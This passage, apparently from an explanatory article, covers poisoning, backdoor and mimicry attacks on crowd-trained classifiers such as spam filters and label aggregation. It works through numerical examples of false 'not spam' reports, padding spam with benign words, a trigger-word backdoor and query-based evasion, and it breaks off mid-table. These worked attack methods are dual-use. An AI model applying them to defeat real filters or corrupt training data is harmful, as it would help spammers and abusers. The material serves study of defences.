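# Crowdsourced data manipulation and mimicry attacks on machine learning classifiers

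## How classifiers depend on strangers, and the two ways to exploit it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as spam or not spam, using a rule learned from labelled examples. Email services, social networks, app stores and antivirus companies use classifiers to sort material that arrives too fast for their staff to read. Many of these classifiers depend on people the operator does not know, both to label the examples and to write the messages, posts and files being sorted.

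Classifiers often depend on strangers for both their training data and the inputs they judge, and an attacker can exploit either. Poisoning corrupts training examples or their labels to change what a classifier learns. Evasion changes an input so that an already trained classifier misjudges it. In a mimicry attack, which is a form of evasion, the attacker gives a harmful input the measured properties of benign inputs while keeping its harmful function.

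### How a classifier learns, and why operators retrain it

A classifier works on features, measured properties of an input such as a word count or the time between posts. During training, an algorithm receives many examples, each with feature values and a label, and adjusts a rule to reproduce the labels as closely as possible. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this supervised learning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They separate the training stage from the deployment stage, when the finished model classifies new, unlabeled inputs. Poisoning happens in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage.

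A small invented spam filter makes this concrete. It keeps the latest 1,000 messages that users reported as spam and the latest 1,000 that users marked as not spam (the "good" messages). For each word it computes

score(word) = log₂ (spam messages with the word ÷ good messages with the word).

"Prize" occurs in 160 spam messages and 10 good ones, a ratio of 16, so its score is +4. "Winner" occurs in 40 spam messages and 10 good ones, so it scores +2. "Meeting" and "minutes" each occur in 20 spam messages and 80 good ones, so each scores −2. To avoid dividing by zero, the filter treats every word as if at least 10 messages of each kind contained it, so a word that occurs in none of them scores 0. The filter adds up the scores of the words in a new message and flags it if the total is 3 or more. An email that contains "prize", "winner" and otherwise neutral words scores 6 and goes to the spam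 folder.

This is a simplified version of a standard method called naive Bayes. Commercial filters use many more features but depend on labels in the same way. According to Word to the Wise's *Engagement filters for B2B mail* (2017), Microsoft's system learns from the sending address and domain, authentication status, headers, body text and attachments.

Labels also go out of date. In *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse*, Elie Bursztein, who worked on abuse prevention at Google, explains that a cat classifier's developers can collect pictures once because cats will look the same for centuries. Phishing pages keep changing, so a classifier for them constantly needs fresh examples. He said that 97 percent of the malicious attachments Gmail blocked on one day differed from those of the day before, though most were variations on recent attacks. A filter that doesn't change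 eventually fails. Microsoft withdrew the SmartScreen spam filters in Outlook and Exchange Server, first released in 2003, as obsolete because spammers had learned to randomise their campaigns and borrow the reputation of legitimate domains. Classifiers therefore have to be retrained, but each round takes in new data from a public that includes the spammers.

### Three sources of crowd data

Crowd labels come from people outside the operator's control. Operators accept them largely because of cost. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) points out that many organisations cannot afford to gather and label their own data, so they collect it from sources they have no reason to trust.

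Paid annotators are one source of labels. An operator posts items on an online marketplace, and workers label them for a small fee each. Even careful workers disagree. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) notes that knowledgeable labellers must make judgment calls on edge cases, and that their own experiences influence those calls. Operators therefore often ask several workers about the same item and combine their answers into a single label, a process called label aggregation. Majority vote is the simplest method. The Dawid–Skene model instead estimates the true labels and each worker's reliability together, and weights workers accordingly. Operators may also check workers with gold questions, which are tasks whose answers the operator already knows.

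User reports and votes are free for the operator. Google (2007) explained that a "report spam" click in Gmail adjusts the user's personal filter, which can override the system-wide one, and is also combined with other users' reports about the same message or sender. If there are many reports, the system soon blocks similar mail. Gmail still has the button, and according to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, the company receives a copy of each message users report. However, anyone can open an account, and one party can open many and present them as separate people. These are called Sybil accounts. In crowdturfing, the attacker achieves a similar result by paying real people to post, follow, review or vote as if they did so of their own accord.

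An operator can reduce this exposure by choosing whom to ask, though it will collect fewer labels. Word to the Wise described Microsoft's Spam Fighters program, which asked a random cross-section of users whether the filter had made the right decision about a message. An attacker cannot volunteer for such a panel, and one who controlled 1 percent of the accounts could expect only about 1 percent of the invitations. Microsoft's *Fighting Junk Email* listed both general user feedback and the answers of users who had opted in to classify mail as inputs to SmartScreen.

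Recorded behaviour is the least visible source of data. Some services have little text to analyse. A YouTube view, for example, is only an event with a time and an origin. Bursztein advises operators of such services to use the sequence of actions that each user generates, or the sequence aimed at one video. They can also train a program on normal behaviour alone and flag anything that departs from it as suspect. This requires no labelling, but people still supply the data, so anyone who can generate a large volume of activity can change what counts as normal.

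Honest crowd data is also noisy. Many Gmail users report mailing lists as spam when they joined the lists themselves and later lost interest. An attacker's false report looks exactly like one of these reports, which is a large part of why false reports are hard to filter out.

### The spam filter under attack

Suppose that a spammer wants the winner-and-prize email delivered. The spammer opens a batch of accounts, sends each one a bland message containing the word "prize", finds the message in the spam folder and clicks "not spam". Each false report enters the set of good messages and pushes out an old one. (Assume here and below that the messages pushed out contained none of the words under discussion.) At the next retraining the scores change:

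| False "not spam" reports | Good messages with "prize" | Score of "prize" | Score of the spam email | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +4 | 6 | flagged |
| 10 | 20 | +3 | 5 | flagged |
| 30 | 40 | +2 | 4 | flagged |
| 70 | 80 | +1 | 3 | flagged |
| 150 | 160 | 0 | 2 | delivered |

The attack succeeds with 150 false reports, or 7.5 percent of the 2,000 training messages. The early reports do the most damage, and the spammer needs twice as many reports for each further point as for the one before.

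Attackers can also use the same button against legitimate senders. If "bakery" occurs in 10 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones, its score is 0. A rival who reports 70 of a bakery's newsletters as spam raises the score to +3, which is enough to get an otherwise neutral message flagged if it contains the word. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) uses "model skewing" for pollution that moves the classifier's boundary in the attacker's favour and "feedback weaponization" for reports aimed at legitimate content. Google has encountered both in practice.

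Mimicry requires no accounts and no retraining. The spammer takes the email that scores 6 and adds the words "meeting" and "minutes", perhaps in small type at the bottom. This lowers the score to 2, so the filter delivers the email, and the recipient can still read the offer of a prize. *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field by Biggio and Roli, describes this as adding "good words" and also mentions misspelling "bad words". An email that offers a "pr1ze" also scores 2, because the filter's training data did not include that spelling. This is also evasion, but it is not mimicry, because the spammer hides a suspicious property without copying anything from ordinary mail.

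An attacker's freedom to imitate harmless inputs depends on what the harmful input has to do. An attacker can pad text with extra words, but a malicious program must still run and do its damage after it is disguised. Its author might therefore add instructions that never execute, which changes the program's features without changing its function.

### Three cases that are easy to confuse

Dishonest labellers give false labels to inputs that may be ordinary. Examples include the 150 accounts that clicked "not spam" and a paid worker who answers wrongly on purpose. When the attacker can change only the labels, researchers call the attack label flipping. Gold questions and limits on how many reports one account may contribute are meant to counter dishonest labelling.

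Honest labellers can also poison a classifier if someone chooses what they see. Suppose the spammer sends ordinary users 300 junk messages padded with "meeting" and "minutes". The users correctly report them as spam, but the spam count for each word rises from 20 to 320, and its score goes from −2 to +2. A genuine email about the minutes of a meeting now scores 4 instead of −4 and lands in the spam folder. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning, because the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. They note that it can arise wherever outsiders submit files to a security platform that labels them itself. A label audit, which checks labels before training and removes those that look wrong, would remove nothing here because every label is correct.

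In the remaining case, called evasion, an attacker disguises an input to a classifier whose training data nobody has tampered with. Checking labels or labellers does not prevent this.

One email can belong to two of these cases at different times. A padded spam message is a mimicry attack when it arrives. Once recipients have reported it and the operator has retrained the classifier, it is a training example, which may help or harm the operator. In the example, "meeting" no longer helps the spammer after retraining, but it now counts against everyone who writes about meetings. The word "mimic" can also mislead, because an attacker can use imitation to poison training data. Vassilev and colleagues mention detectors for industrial plants that operators retrain on data from the running plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period teaches the detector to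 accept them.

### What attackers know and what they want

Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's possible knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters, which in the spam filter are the word scores. A white-box attacker knows all four and can look up which added words would lower a message's spam score the most. A gray-box attacker knows some of them. For example, an attacker who knows that the filter counts words may collect spam and ordinary mail, train a stand-in called a surrogate classifier, and design the attack against it, hoping it also works on the real filter. A black-box attacker can do little more than send test messages to an account and see which folder they reach. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker has some knowledge, because anyone who attacks a spam filter knows what it is for and can guess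 roughly what it measures.

White-box attackers may be rare in practice, but researchers assume them to find out how bad the damage could get. For judging defences, it is even more important to assume an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, because attacks designed without the defence in mind are easier to stop.

Cinà and colleagues distinguish three aims of poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to make the classifier fail in general, as when padded junk mail ruins a filter for everyone who holds meetings. Targeted poisoning is meant to cause errors only on particular inputs, such as the bakery's newsletters. A backdoor is a learned fault that makes a classifier err only when a chosen trigger is present. To plant one in the spam filter, the attacker invents a word, "zorvex", and marks 160 bland messages containing it as not spam. The word's score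 becomes −4. Any email with "winner" and "prize" that also includes "zorvex" then scores 2 and gets through. Other people's mail is unaffected because nobody else uses the word.

General failure is easier for the operator to notice than a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues observe that general failure usually shows up in routine performance figures, whereas a backdoor stays hidden unless someone happens to test the trigger. But a backdoor is also harder to carry out, because the attacker must control some of the training data and place the trigger in later inputs.

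### Error rates

A classifier that blocks abuse can flag a benign input, which is a false positive, or miss a harmful one, which is a false negative. Its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags, and its true positive rate is the share of harmful inputs it flags. If a filter flags 10 of 1,000 good messages and 900 of 1,000 spam messages, its false positive rate is 1 percent and its true positive rate is 90 percent.

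Many classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold for action. Lowering the threshold can raise both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. For example, lowering the spam filter's threshold from 3 to 2 would catch the email that 150 false reports let through, but it would also flag a good message whose only suspicious word is "winner". Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, treats finding this balance as one of the main difficulties of running such a system. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under it (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

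How much to trust a flag depends on both rates and on how common harmful inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are spam. A filter that catches 90 percent of spam and wrongly flags 1 percent of good messages will flag 90 spam messages and 99 good ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 48 percent. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be misleading when harmful inputs are rare. This filter's accuracy is 98.9 percent, while a filter that never flags anything reaches 99 percent.

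A single performance figure is seldom enough for a classifier under attack. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring performance repeatedly as the attack grows stronger, and they call the result a security evaluation curve. The table of false reports above is a very small example of such a curve.

### Kinds of evidence

Vassilev and colleagues write that operators and researchers in this field tend to adopt defences because they appear to work, without proof that they will withstand the next attack. How widely a finding applies therefore depends on the method used to obtain it.

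| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | What holds for every attack within stated assumptions | Whether real crowds and systems meet those assumptions |
| Simulation on recorded data | How a method responds as the number and tactics of invented attackers vary | Whether real attackers behave like the invented ones |
| Laboratory experiment | How much a given attack or defence changes a classifier's errors, with other conditions held fixed | Whether an attacker could get the same access to a live service |
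| Test on a deployed system | Whether an attack got past a live service at the time of the test | Why it did, if the operator keeps the system secret, or whether it still would |
| Incident record | That people attempt the attack outside research, and sometimes what followed | How common it is, since attacks that nobody notices leave no record |
| Measurement of the crowd | How many workers or accounts cheat, collude or automate their answers in one place and period | How much damage their answers do to a classifier |

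## What can be proved about false labels and imitation

### How attackers break a majority vote

Suppose an operator shows each message to five workers and keeps the majority's answer as the label. Each worker is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are. Now attackers join the crowd and always vote for the wrong answer. Each pair of attackers raises by one the number of honest workers who have to be right:

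| Attackers | Total votes | Right votes needed | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 74% |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 0.8⁵ = 33% |
| 6 | 11 | 6 | 0% |

The factor 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five honest workers are right, and the factor 5 is the number of ways to choose four. If the operator pays for exactly five answers, attackers do more harm, because they also take honest workers' places. With two attackers among the five, all three honest workers must be right for the majority to be correct, which happens 51 percent of the time (0.8³).

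Hiring more workers helps only if attackers make up a small enough share of the crowd. If n honest workers are each right with probability p, and k attackers always vote wrong, then on average np votes are right. This is more than half of all n + k votes only if k is less than (2p − 1)n. At 80 percent accuracy, attackers must therefore make up less than 37.5 percent of the crowd. Below that share, a bigger crowd is more accurate. The majority is right 89 percent of the time with 25 honest workers and 10 attackers, compared with 74 percent with 5 and 2. Above that share, a bigger crowd is less accurate, and 25 honest workers with 20 attackers get only 10 percent of labels right. Honest workers' mistakes lower the limit, which would be 50 percent if they never erred.

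### Why answers alone cannot reveal the truth

An operator who wants to weight workers by reliability has to judge it from their answers, and there is a limit to what the operator can learn from them.

Suppose 30 percent of messages are spam and every worker is right 80 percent of the time. Three workers answer "spam", "spam" and "not spam" about one message. The probability of these answers has two parts, one for each thing the message might be:

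- it is spam, and two workers are right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0384
- it is not spam, and one worker is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0224

The total is 0.0608. If we swap the classes and the error rates, 70 percent of messages are spam and every worker is right only 20 percent of the time. The part for spam becomes 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0224, the part for "not spam" becomes 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0384, and the total is again 0.0608. The totals also match for every other possible set of answers, and when each worker has a different error rate. The two descriptions therefore have the same likelihood, which is the probability they give to the observed answers. They assign opposite labels to every message, and adding more messages or workers doesn't help to tell which description is correct.

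So a method needs information from elsewhere. It can assume that most workers do better than chance, which rules out the second description. Aggregation methods such as the Dawid–Skene model usually make this assumption implicitly by starting from the majority's answers. Alternatively, the operator can use gold questions. If five workers answer one gold question and four are right, the result is 64 times as likely under the 80 percent description as under the 20 percent one. A handful of gold questions can therefore determine which description is correct, although the operator needs many more to judge each worker separately.

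Gold questions, whose answers the operator already knows, can even help the operator get useful information from workers who lie. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* models a worker's skill separately from the worker's intention. An unskilled worker guesses, while a skilled attacker identifies the right answer and then avoids it. On a question with two options, the operator can reverse that attacker's vote. The model assumes that workers cannot recognise the gold questions, because an attacker who could would answer those honestly and lie on the rest. The paper also describes "crafty" attackers, who answer easy questions correctly and lie only on harder ones, but its experiments cover only the simple kind.

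### How many malicious examples a learner can tolerate

An attacker who supplies training examples can also create two situations that look the same. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, used this idea to prove a limit on every learning algorithm. In their model, a learner asks for examples of each class, and each time there is a fixed probability that an attacker supplies the example instead. The learner must produce a rule that misses less than a share e of harmful inputs and wrongly flags less than a share e of benign ones. Kearns and Li proved that it can guarantee this only if the attacker's share of the examples is below

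e ÷ (1 + e).

The limit is 1/11, or about 9.1 percent, for an error of 10 percent, and just under 1 percent for an error of 1 percent.

A spam-filtering example makes the proof easier to follow. Suppose everyone agrees that lottery offers are spam and personal letters are good, but invoices and newsletters are in doubt. In situation A, invoices are spam and newsletters are good. In situation B, it is the other way round. In both, lottery offers make up 90 percent of spam, personal letters make up 90 percent of good mail, and the doubtful kinds make up the rest.

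The attacker controls one example in eleven. In situation A, invoices are spam and newsletters are good mail, and the attacker submits both with the wrong label. Out of eleven examples labelled spam, the learner then receives on average nine lottery offers and one invoice, all correctly labelled, and one mislabelled newsletter. In situation B, newsletters are spam and invoices are good mail, and the attacker again submits both with the wrong label. The eleven examples are still nine lottery offers, one invoice and one newsletter, but now the invoice is the mislabelled one. The examples labelled good mail are also the same in both situations, so the learner has to guess which kind of mail is spam, however much data or computing power it has. If it guesses wrong, it misses 10 percent of spam and flags 10 percent of good mail.

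This is a worst-case result in two senses. The attacker knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the current state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. The guarantee must also hold for every possible distribution of inputs, including awkward ones like the mail above. So the theorem does not mean that 9 percent of bad examples will cause 10 percent errors in a particular spam filter. For example, if invoices were very rare, confusion about them would cause few errors.

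Kearns and Li also prove that when there are finitely many candidate rules, a learner can succeed if the attacker's share is below e/4, or 2.5 percent for an error of 10 percent. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample, although the search may take impractically long. The limit on the attacker's share for such problems therefore lies between e/4 and e/(1 + e).

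A learner can do better if its rule can make random choices. In the mail example, a filter that flags invoices and newsletters at random half the time makes 5 percent errors in either situation, instead of the 10 percent it would make after a wrong guess. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that randomised rules can in general halve the best achievable error of m/(1 − m), where m is the malicious share. Kearns and Li's figure is therefore best read as a limit on rules that always give the same verdict on the same input. The error of a randomised rule still depends on m, and the filter in the example would block half of a legitimate sender's invoices.

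Random label errors are far easier to handle than deliberate ones. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach arbitrarily high accuracy when each label is flipped independently at any fixed rate below one half. If 40 percent of labels are wrong at random, each kind of message still gets its correct label 60 percent of the time, so with enough examples the learner can identify the correct label. An attacker instead concentrates false labels where the learner has the least evidence. An operator who knows only that 10 percent of labels are wrong therefore cannot tell how much damage to expect.

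Learners that see only one class are even more fragile. Kearns and Li considered rules that flag an input when certain features are present and others are absent, chosen from n yes-or-no features. They showed that a learner given examples of only one class can tolerate only a malicious share below e/(n − 1), where e is the allowed error. With 101 features and an allowed error of 10 percent, the limit is one example in a thousand. This is a concern for operators who train only on normal behaviour.

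### Scoring workers by their disagreements

Despite these limits, some methods can find attackers under more favourable assumptions. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) presents two algorithms that give each worker a penalty score using only the workers' answers. Both ignore items on which everyone agrees, since those items don't help identify unreliable workers.

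The soft-penalty algorithm assigns one penalty point to each side of a disputed item and divides it equally among the workers on that side. If four workers answer "spam" and one answers "not spam", the four get a quarter of a point each and the dissenter gets a whole point. A worker's score is their average penalty across the disputed items they labelled. The operator then removes the workers with the highest scores.

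Jagabathula and colleagues proved that if there are no attackers and honest workers beat chance on average, more reliable workers can expect lower penalties. They then added attackers who give the same answer to everything, which is realistic because about 30, 17 and 9 percent of workers in three recorded datasets did so. Removing everyone who always gives the same answer could also remove an honest worker who received only good messages and correctly called them all good. The soft-penalty algorithm avoids this mistake because such a worker rarely disagrees with other honest workers.

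For honest workers to have lower expected penalties than these attackers, the share of honest workers multiplied by their average accuracy must exceed one half. At 80 percent accuracy, attackers must stay below 37.5 percent of the crowd, the same threshold as for majority voting. A second condition must also hold, and it becomes stricter as the attackers' favourite answer becomes more common among the true labels. For example, when most mail is good, an attacker who labels every message good is usually right and therefore hard to distinguish from an honest worker.

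When both conditions hold and the operator sets the cutoff between the two groups' expected penalties, the share of attackers who escape detection tends to zero as the crowd grows. The number of answers needed from each worker grows only logarithmically with the number of workers. Some honest workers with low accuracy will also be removed, which the operator may accept.

Attackers who work together can defeat this algorithm. Suppose 100 honest workers, who are always right, label 1,000 items, with five of them on each item. Six attackers label every item wrongly. On each item, every honest worker gets a fifth of a point and every attacker gets a sixth, so the operator throws out the honest workers. Majority voting also gets every label wrong.

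The hard-penalty algorithm is meant for this situation. For each disputed item, it gives one penalty point to just one worker on each side, choosing workers so that the points are spread as evenly as possible. It then adds up each worker's points instead of averaging them. In the example, the 1,000 points on the wrong side fall on six attackers, about 167 each. The 1,000 points on the right side can be spread over 100 honest workers, who get 10 each if they each labelled 50 items. The algorithm uses the fact that attackers outnumber honest workers on every item but not in the crowd as a whole. To label an item, Jagabathula and colleagues compare the two workers who got points for it and accept the answer of the one with the lower total, which gives the right label every time in this example.

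But no method of this kind can stop attackers who choose their targets well. Suppose only five honest workers have labelled any of a group of 200 items. Five attackers each pick a different one of them, label the same items and give the opposite answers. The two groups' answers now mirror each other, and the operator cannot tell from the answers which group is honest. Jagabathula and colleagues proved that, for any aggregation method, there is a set of true labels for which the method gets at least half of these 200 items wrong. In general, k attackers can cause errors on at least half of the largest set of items labelled by no more than k honest workers in total. The hard-penalty method comes within a constant factor of this limit if honest workers are always right and the distribution of items among them meets some further conditions.

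The theorem covers methods that use only the answers, so it doesn't limit methods that also use gold questions or knowledge about the accounts. It also assumes that attackers can see honest workers' answers. Public ratings are visible in this way, and because people choose what to rate, some products have only a few honest reviews. On a paid marketplace, the operator can hide the answers and assign items at random, which makes isolated groups of items rarer. Under these conditions, the guaranteed damage grows in proportion to the number of attackers and shrinks as more honest workers label each item.

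On five recorded datasets, removing up to ten workers with these algorithms improved the accuracy of standard aggregation methods by 9.8 percent on average. This shows that the removed workers' answers were unhelpful, but the workers may not have been malicious.

### How imitation limits detection

A mimicry attack creates the same problem for a detector as mirrored answers do for an operator. No rule can separate harmful inputs from benign ones if they look alike, and this result can be stated precisely.

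Let h(x) be the share of harmful inputs with feature values x, and b(x) the share of benign inputs with those values. A detector flags some set of values F. Its true positive rate is the sum of h(x) over F, and its false positive rate is the sum of b(x) over F. Therefore

true positive rate − false positive rate = sum over F of [h(x) − b(x)].

This sum is largest when F contains exactly the values that are more common among harmful inputs. This maximum is the total variation distance between the two distributions, and it equals half the sum of |h(x) − b(x)| over all values. No detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than this distance, however much data its developers have.

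Suppose a detector sees only whether an account posts slowly, moderately or fast. Among benign accounts, 70 percent post slowly, 20 percent moderately and 10 percent fast. Among harmful accounts, the shares are 50, 20 and 30 percent. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.2. Flagging all fast accounts catches 30 percent of harmful accounts and 10 percent of benign ones, a difference of 0.2. No rule based on this feature has a larger difference.

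Researchers often report a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of ln(h(x)/b(x)) over harmful inputs, and its unit is the nat. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

total variation distance ≤ √(KL divergence ÷ 2).

If an attacker imitates benign inputs so closely that the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, the total variation distance is at most √0.01 = 0.1. An operator who accepts a false positive rate of 1 percent can then detect at most 11 percent of attacks. The actual figure may be much lower. If the detector's scores follow a bell curve and harmful inputs score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average, the KL divergence is also 0.02 nats, but the best detector catches only 1.7 percent of attacks at that false positive rate.

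### Why many observations help the defender

Imitation becomes harder to sustain when the detector can combine many observations, such as all the posts from one account. The KL divergence of independent observations adds up, so 100 posts at 0.02 nats each have a total divergence of 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality then allows a total variation distance of up to 1, which is no limit at all. The bell-curve example shows how much detection is really possible. When the detector averages n scores, random variation shrinks and the difference between harmful and benign accounts grows from 0.2 to 0.2 × √n standard deviations:

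| Posts per account | Total KL divergence (nats) | Detection limit from Pinsker's inequality | Detection by the best rule for bell-curve scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 11% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 51% | 9% |
| 100 | 2 | none | 37% |
| 400 | 8 | none | 95% |

All figures are for a false positive rate of 1 percent. To keep the limit at 11 percent over 100 posts, the attacker would have to reduce the divergence of each post from 0.02 to 0.0002 nats.

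Attackers can escape this arithmetic by spreading their posts over many Sybil accounts, so that no account supplies enough observations, unless the operator can link the accounts. Attackers also benefit because posts from one account are seldom independent. If a benign user's habits make all of that user's posts unusual in the same way, 100 of them may carry little more information than a few.

### A game between filter and spammer

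The total variation bound limits how well any detector can do against a given degree of imitation, but it doesn't determine how closely attackers will imitate. That depends on what they lose by doing so. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats the problem as a game in which both sides have gains and losses. In spam filtering, the operator loses something when the filter misses a spam message and usually much more when it blocks a good one. The spammer gains from each delivered message but loses something with each change to it.

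The game starts with an ordinary naive Bayes filter, like the word-scoring filter described earlier. The spammer knows the filter and looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings a message below the threshold. The spammer makes these changes if they cost less than delivery is worth, and otherwise sends the message unchanged. For the winner-and-prize email, the changes are adding "meeting" and "minutes". Finding the cheapest changes is hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues give a method that approximates them to any desired precision.

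The operator then replies with a filter that accounts for the spammer's strategy. For each incoming message, this filter adds up how common the spam messages are that the spammer would have turned into it. The ordinary filter accepts a message with "prize", "winner", "meeting" and "minutes". The new filter treats it as a likely disguise of the winner-and-prize email and flags it unless good messages with those four words are common enough to outweigh this.

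Dalvi and colleagues tested the approach on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 of them legitimate and 481 spam. They valued each delivered spam message at 20 points and charged the spammer one point for each added word or each word replaced by a synonym. With the lowest of their three penalties for blocking good mail, the results were:

| Spammer's tactic | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expects the tactic |
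|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 of 481 | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 of 481 | 93 of 481 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 of 481 | 164 of 481 |

The new filter blocked at most one legitimate message in these tests, so it was not simply flagging more mail of every kind. But the tests did not include an adaptive attacker. The spammers behaved exactly as the filter's design assumed and believed they were facing the ordinary filter. Both sides also knew each other's costs, and nobody had tampered with the training data.

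Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, and in each round the spammer fitted a simple model to the filter's latest decisions. In the version where the spammer added words, the game did not reach a stable state. Once the spammer used certain good words heavily, the filter stopped treating them as good, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then treated them as good again, and the spammer returned to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, both above that of an ordinary filter.

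A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists if every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible. They did not settle whether one exists in general, so their analysis does not guarantee that retraining will eventually reach an equilibrium.

### Finding a cheap disguise by trial and error

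Few spammers have a copy of the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how well a black-box attacker can evade a filter by sending it test messages. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one that gets through, and tries to find a message that gets through with as few changes as possible to the ideal sales pitch.

Their main results concern linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, as many spam filters do. If the features are continuous quantities, the attacker can get as close as desired to the disguise that needs the least change, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (like n² or n³, rather than doubling with each added feature). If the features are yes-or-no properties, such as the presence of a word, and every change counts equally, the attacker can find a disguise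 that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

The procedure for words starts from the good message and moves towards the sales pitch:

1. List every difference between the current message and the ideal pitch.
2. Undo one difference at a time, and keep each change after which the message still gets through.
3. Try to replace two of the remaining differences with a single new one, and again keep whatever still gets through.
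4. Repeat until nothing more works.

Suppose the procedure stopped at a message with 20 changes although one with 9 would also get through. Setting aside any changes the two messages share, the most useful change in the shorter list must lower the score more than the two least useful changes in the longer list combined. Step 3 would have swapped those two changes for that one, so the procedure could not have stopped. The attacker can therefore find a disguise that needs few changes without learning the filter's weights, even though Lowd and Meek proved that determining whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is computationally intractable in the worst case.

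They tried an optimised version on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. With a list of 1,000 common words, the median attack on a naive Bayes filter changed 34 words and took about 25,000 queries. Against a maximum entropy filter, another linear type, the medians were 12 words and about 10,000 queries. Over half of the disguises changed at most 17 percent more words than the minimum needed, and the worst changed 50 percent more. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker found no starting point, which were 16 percent of those against naive Bayes and 28 percent of those against maximum entropy.

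Ten thousand test messages are a lot for a service that limits or watches new accounts, so an attack that needs only polynomially many messages can still be noticed. Lowd and Meek designed the procedure to be easy to analyse and expected that knowledge of spam would considerably reduce the number of messages needed. They left open whether what the attacker learns stays useful after the operator retrains the filter.

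The result doesn't hold for every classifier. If a filter accepts only two very specific messages, an attacker who knows the one further from their original message can find the closer one only by luck or exhaustive search. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the result from linear filters to classifiers for which either the flagged inputs or the accepted ones form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two members is also in the set. An attacker can evade these classifiers with close to the smallest possible change to the input, using polynomially many queries and without reconstructing the classifier's boundary.

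### Where the assumptions fail

The total variation bound permits perfect imitation, but a spammer who reached a distance of zero by sending only ordinary letters would sell nothing. The proofs cannot establish how much the need to preserve the harmful function limits imitation, but Dalvi and colleagues' figures give a sense of it. A spammer free to add any words got all 481 messages past the ordinary filter, while one who had to express the same offer in synonyms had 73 blocked. Both tests counted one point per word, a value the researchers chose. Neither Dalvi and colleagues nor Lowd and Meek measured how much business a real spammer loses by replacing "free" with a less attractive word.

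Attackers also cannot always produce the features they want. Lowd and Meek assume that an attacker can submit any combination of feature values, which they call an idealisation. The assumption is nearly true for a bag of words, but some combinations of a program's features may not correspond to any file that runs.

A detector measures only some of an input's features, so two programs that behave quite differently can have identical values for everything it measures. The total variation distance is then zero, and the detector is useless against that attack. The operator can respond by measuring another feature. Suppose spam matches good mail word for word, but 60 percent of the spam comes from newly registered domains, compared with 5 percent of good mail. Adding the age of the domain raises the distance from zero to at least 0.55. An added feature cannot lower the distance, because a detector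 can classify inputs without using it. The advantage lasts until spammers learn to copy that feature too, for example by sending from older domains.

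## Simulated attacks on the pooling of workers' answers

The proofs do not show how much damage a few dishonest workers do to an ordinary set of labels. To measure it, researchers have taken recorded answers from real marketplace workers, added answers from simulated attackers, and run an aggregation method on the mixture. Nobody opened false accounts on a live marketplace, so no operator had a chance to notice the attack. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and most of the recorded answers come from datasets published between 2008 and 2017.

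### How the Dawid–Skene model rates workers

Majority voting counts every worker equally, while the Dawid–Skene model gives each worker two parameters. In spam labelling, α is the probability that the worker answers "spam" when the message is spam, and β is the probability that the worker answers "not spam" when it is not. The model also includes p, the share of messages that are spam. The operator knows none of these values, so the model estimates them by expectation maximisation, a procedure that alternates between two steps.

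The label step treats the workers' parameters as correct and computes two products for each message:

- A₁ = p × (α for each worker who answered "spam") × (1 − α for each worker who answered "not spam")
- A₀ = (1 − p) × (1 − β for each worker who answered "spam") × (β for each worker who answered "not spam")

The probability that the message is spam is A₁ ÷ (A₁ + A₀).

The worker step treats these probabilities as correct and re-estimates each worker's α and β. A worker's new α is the sum of the spam probabilities of the messages the worker called spam, divided by the same sum for all messages the worker labelled. The new β is calculated the same way, using the probabilities and answers for "not spam". The new p is the average spam probability.

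Suppose two workers have labelled the same four messages:

| Message | Current probability of spam | Worker A | Worker B |
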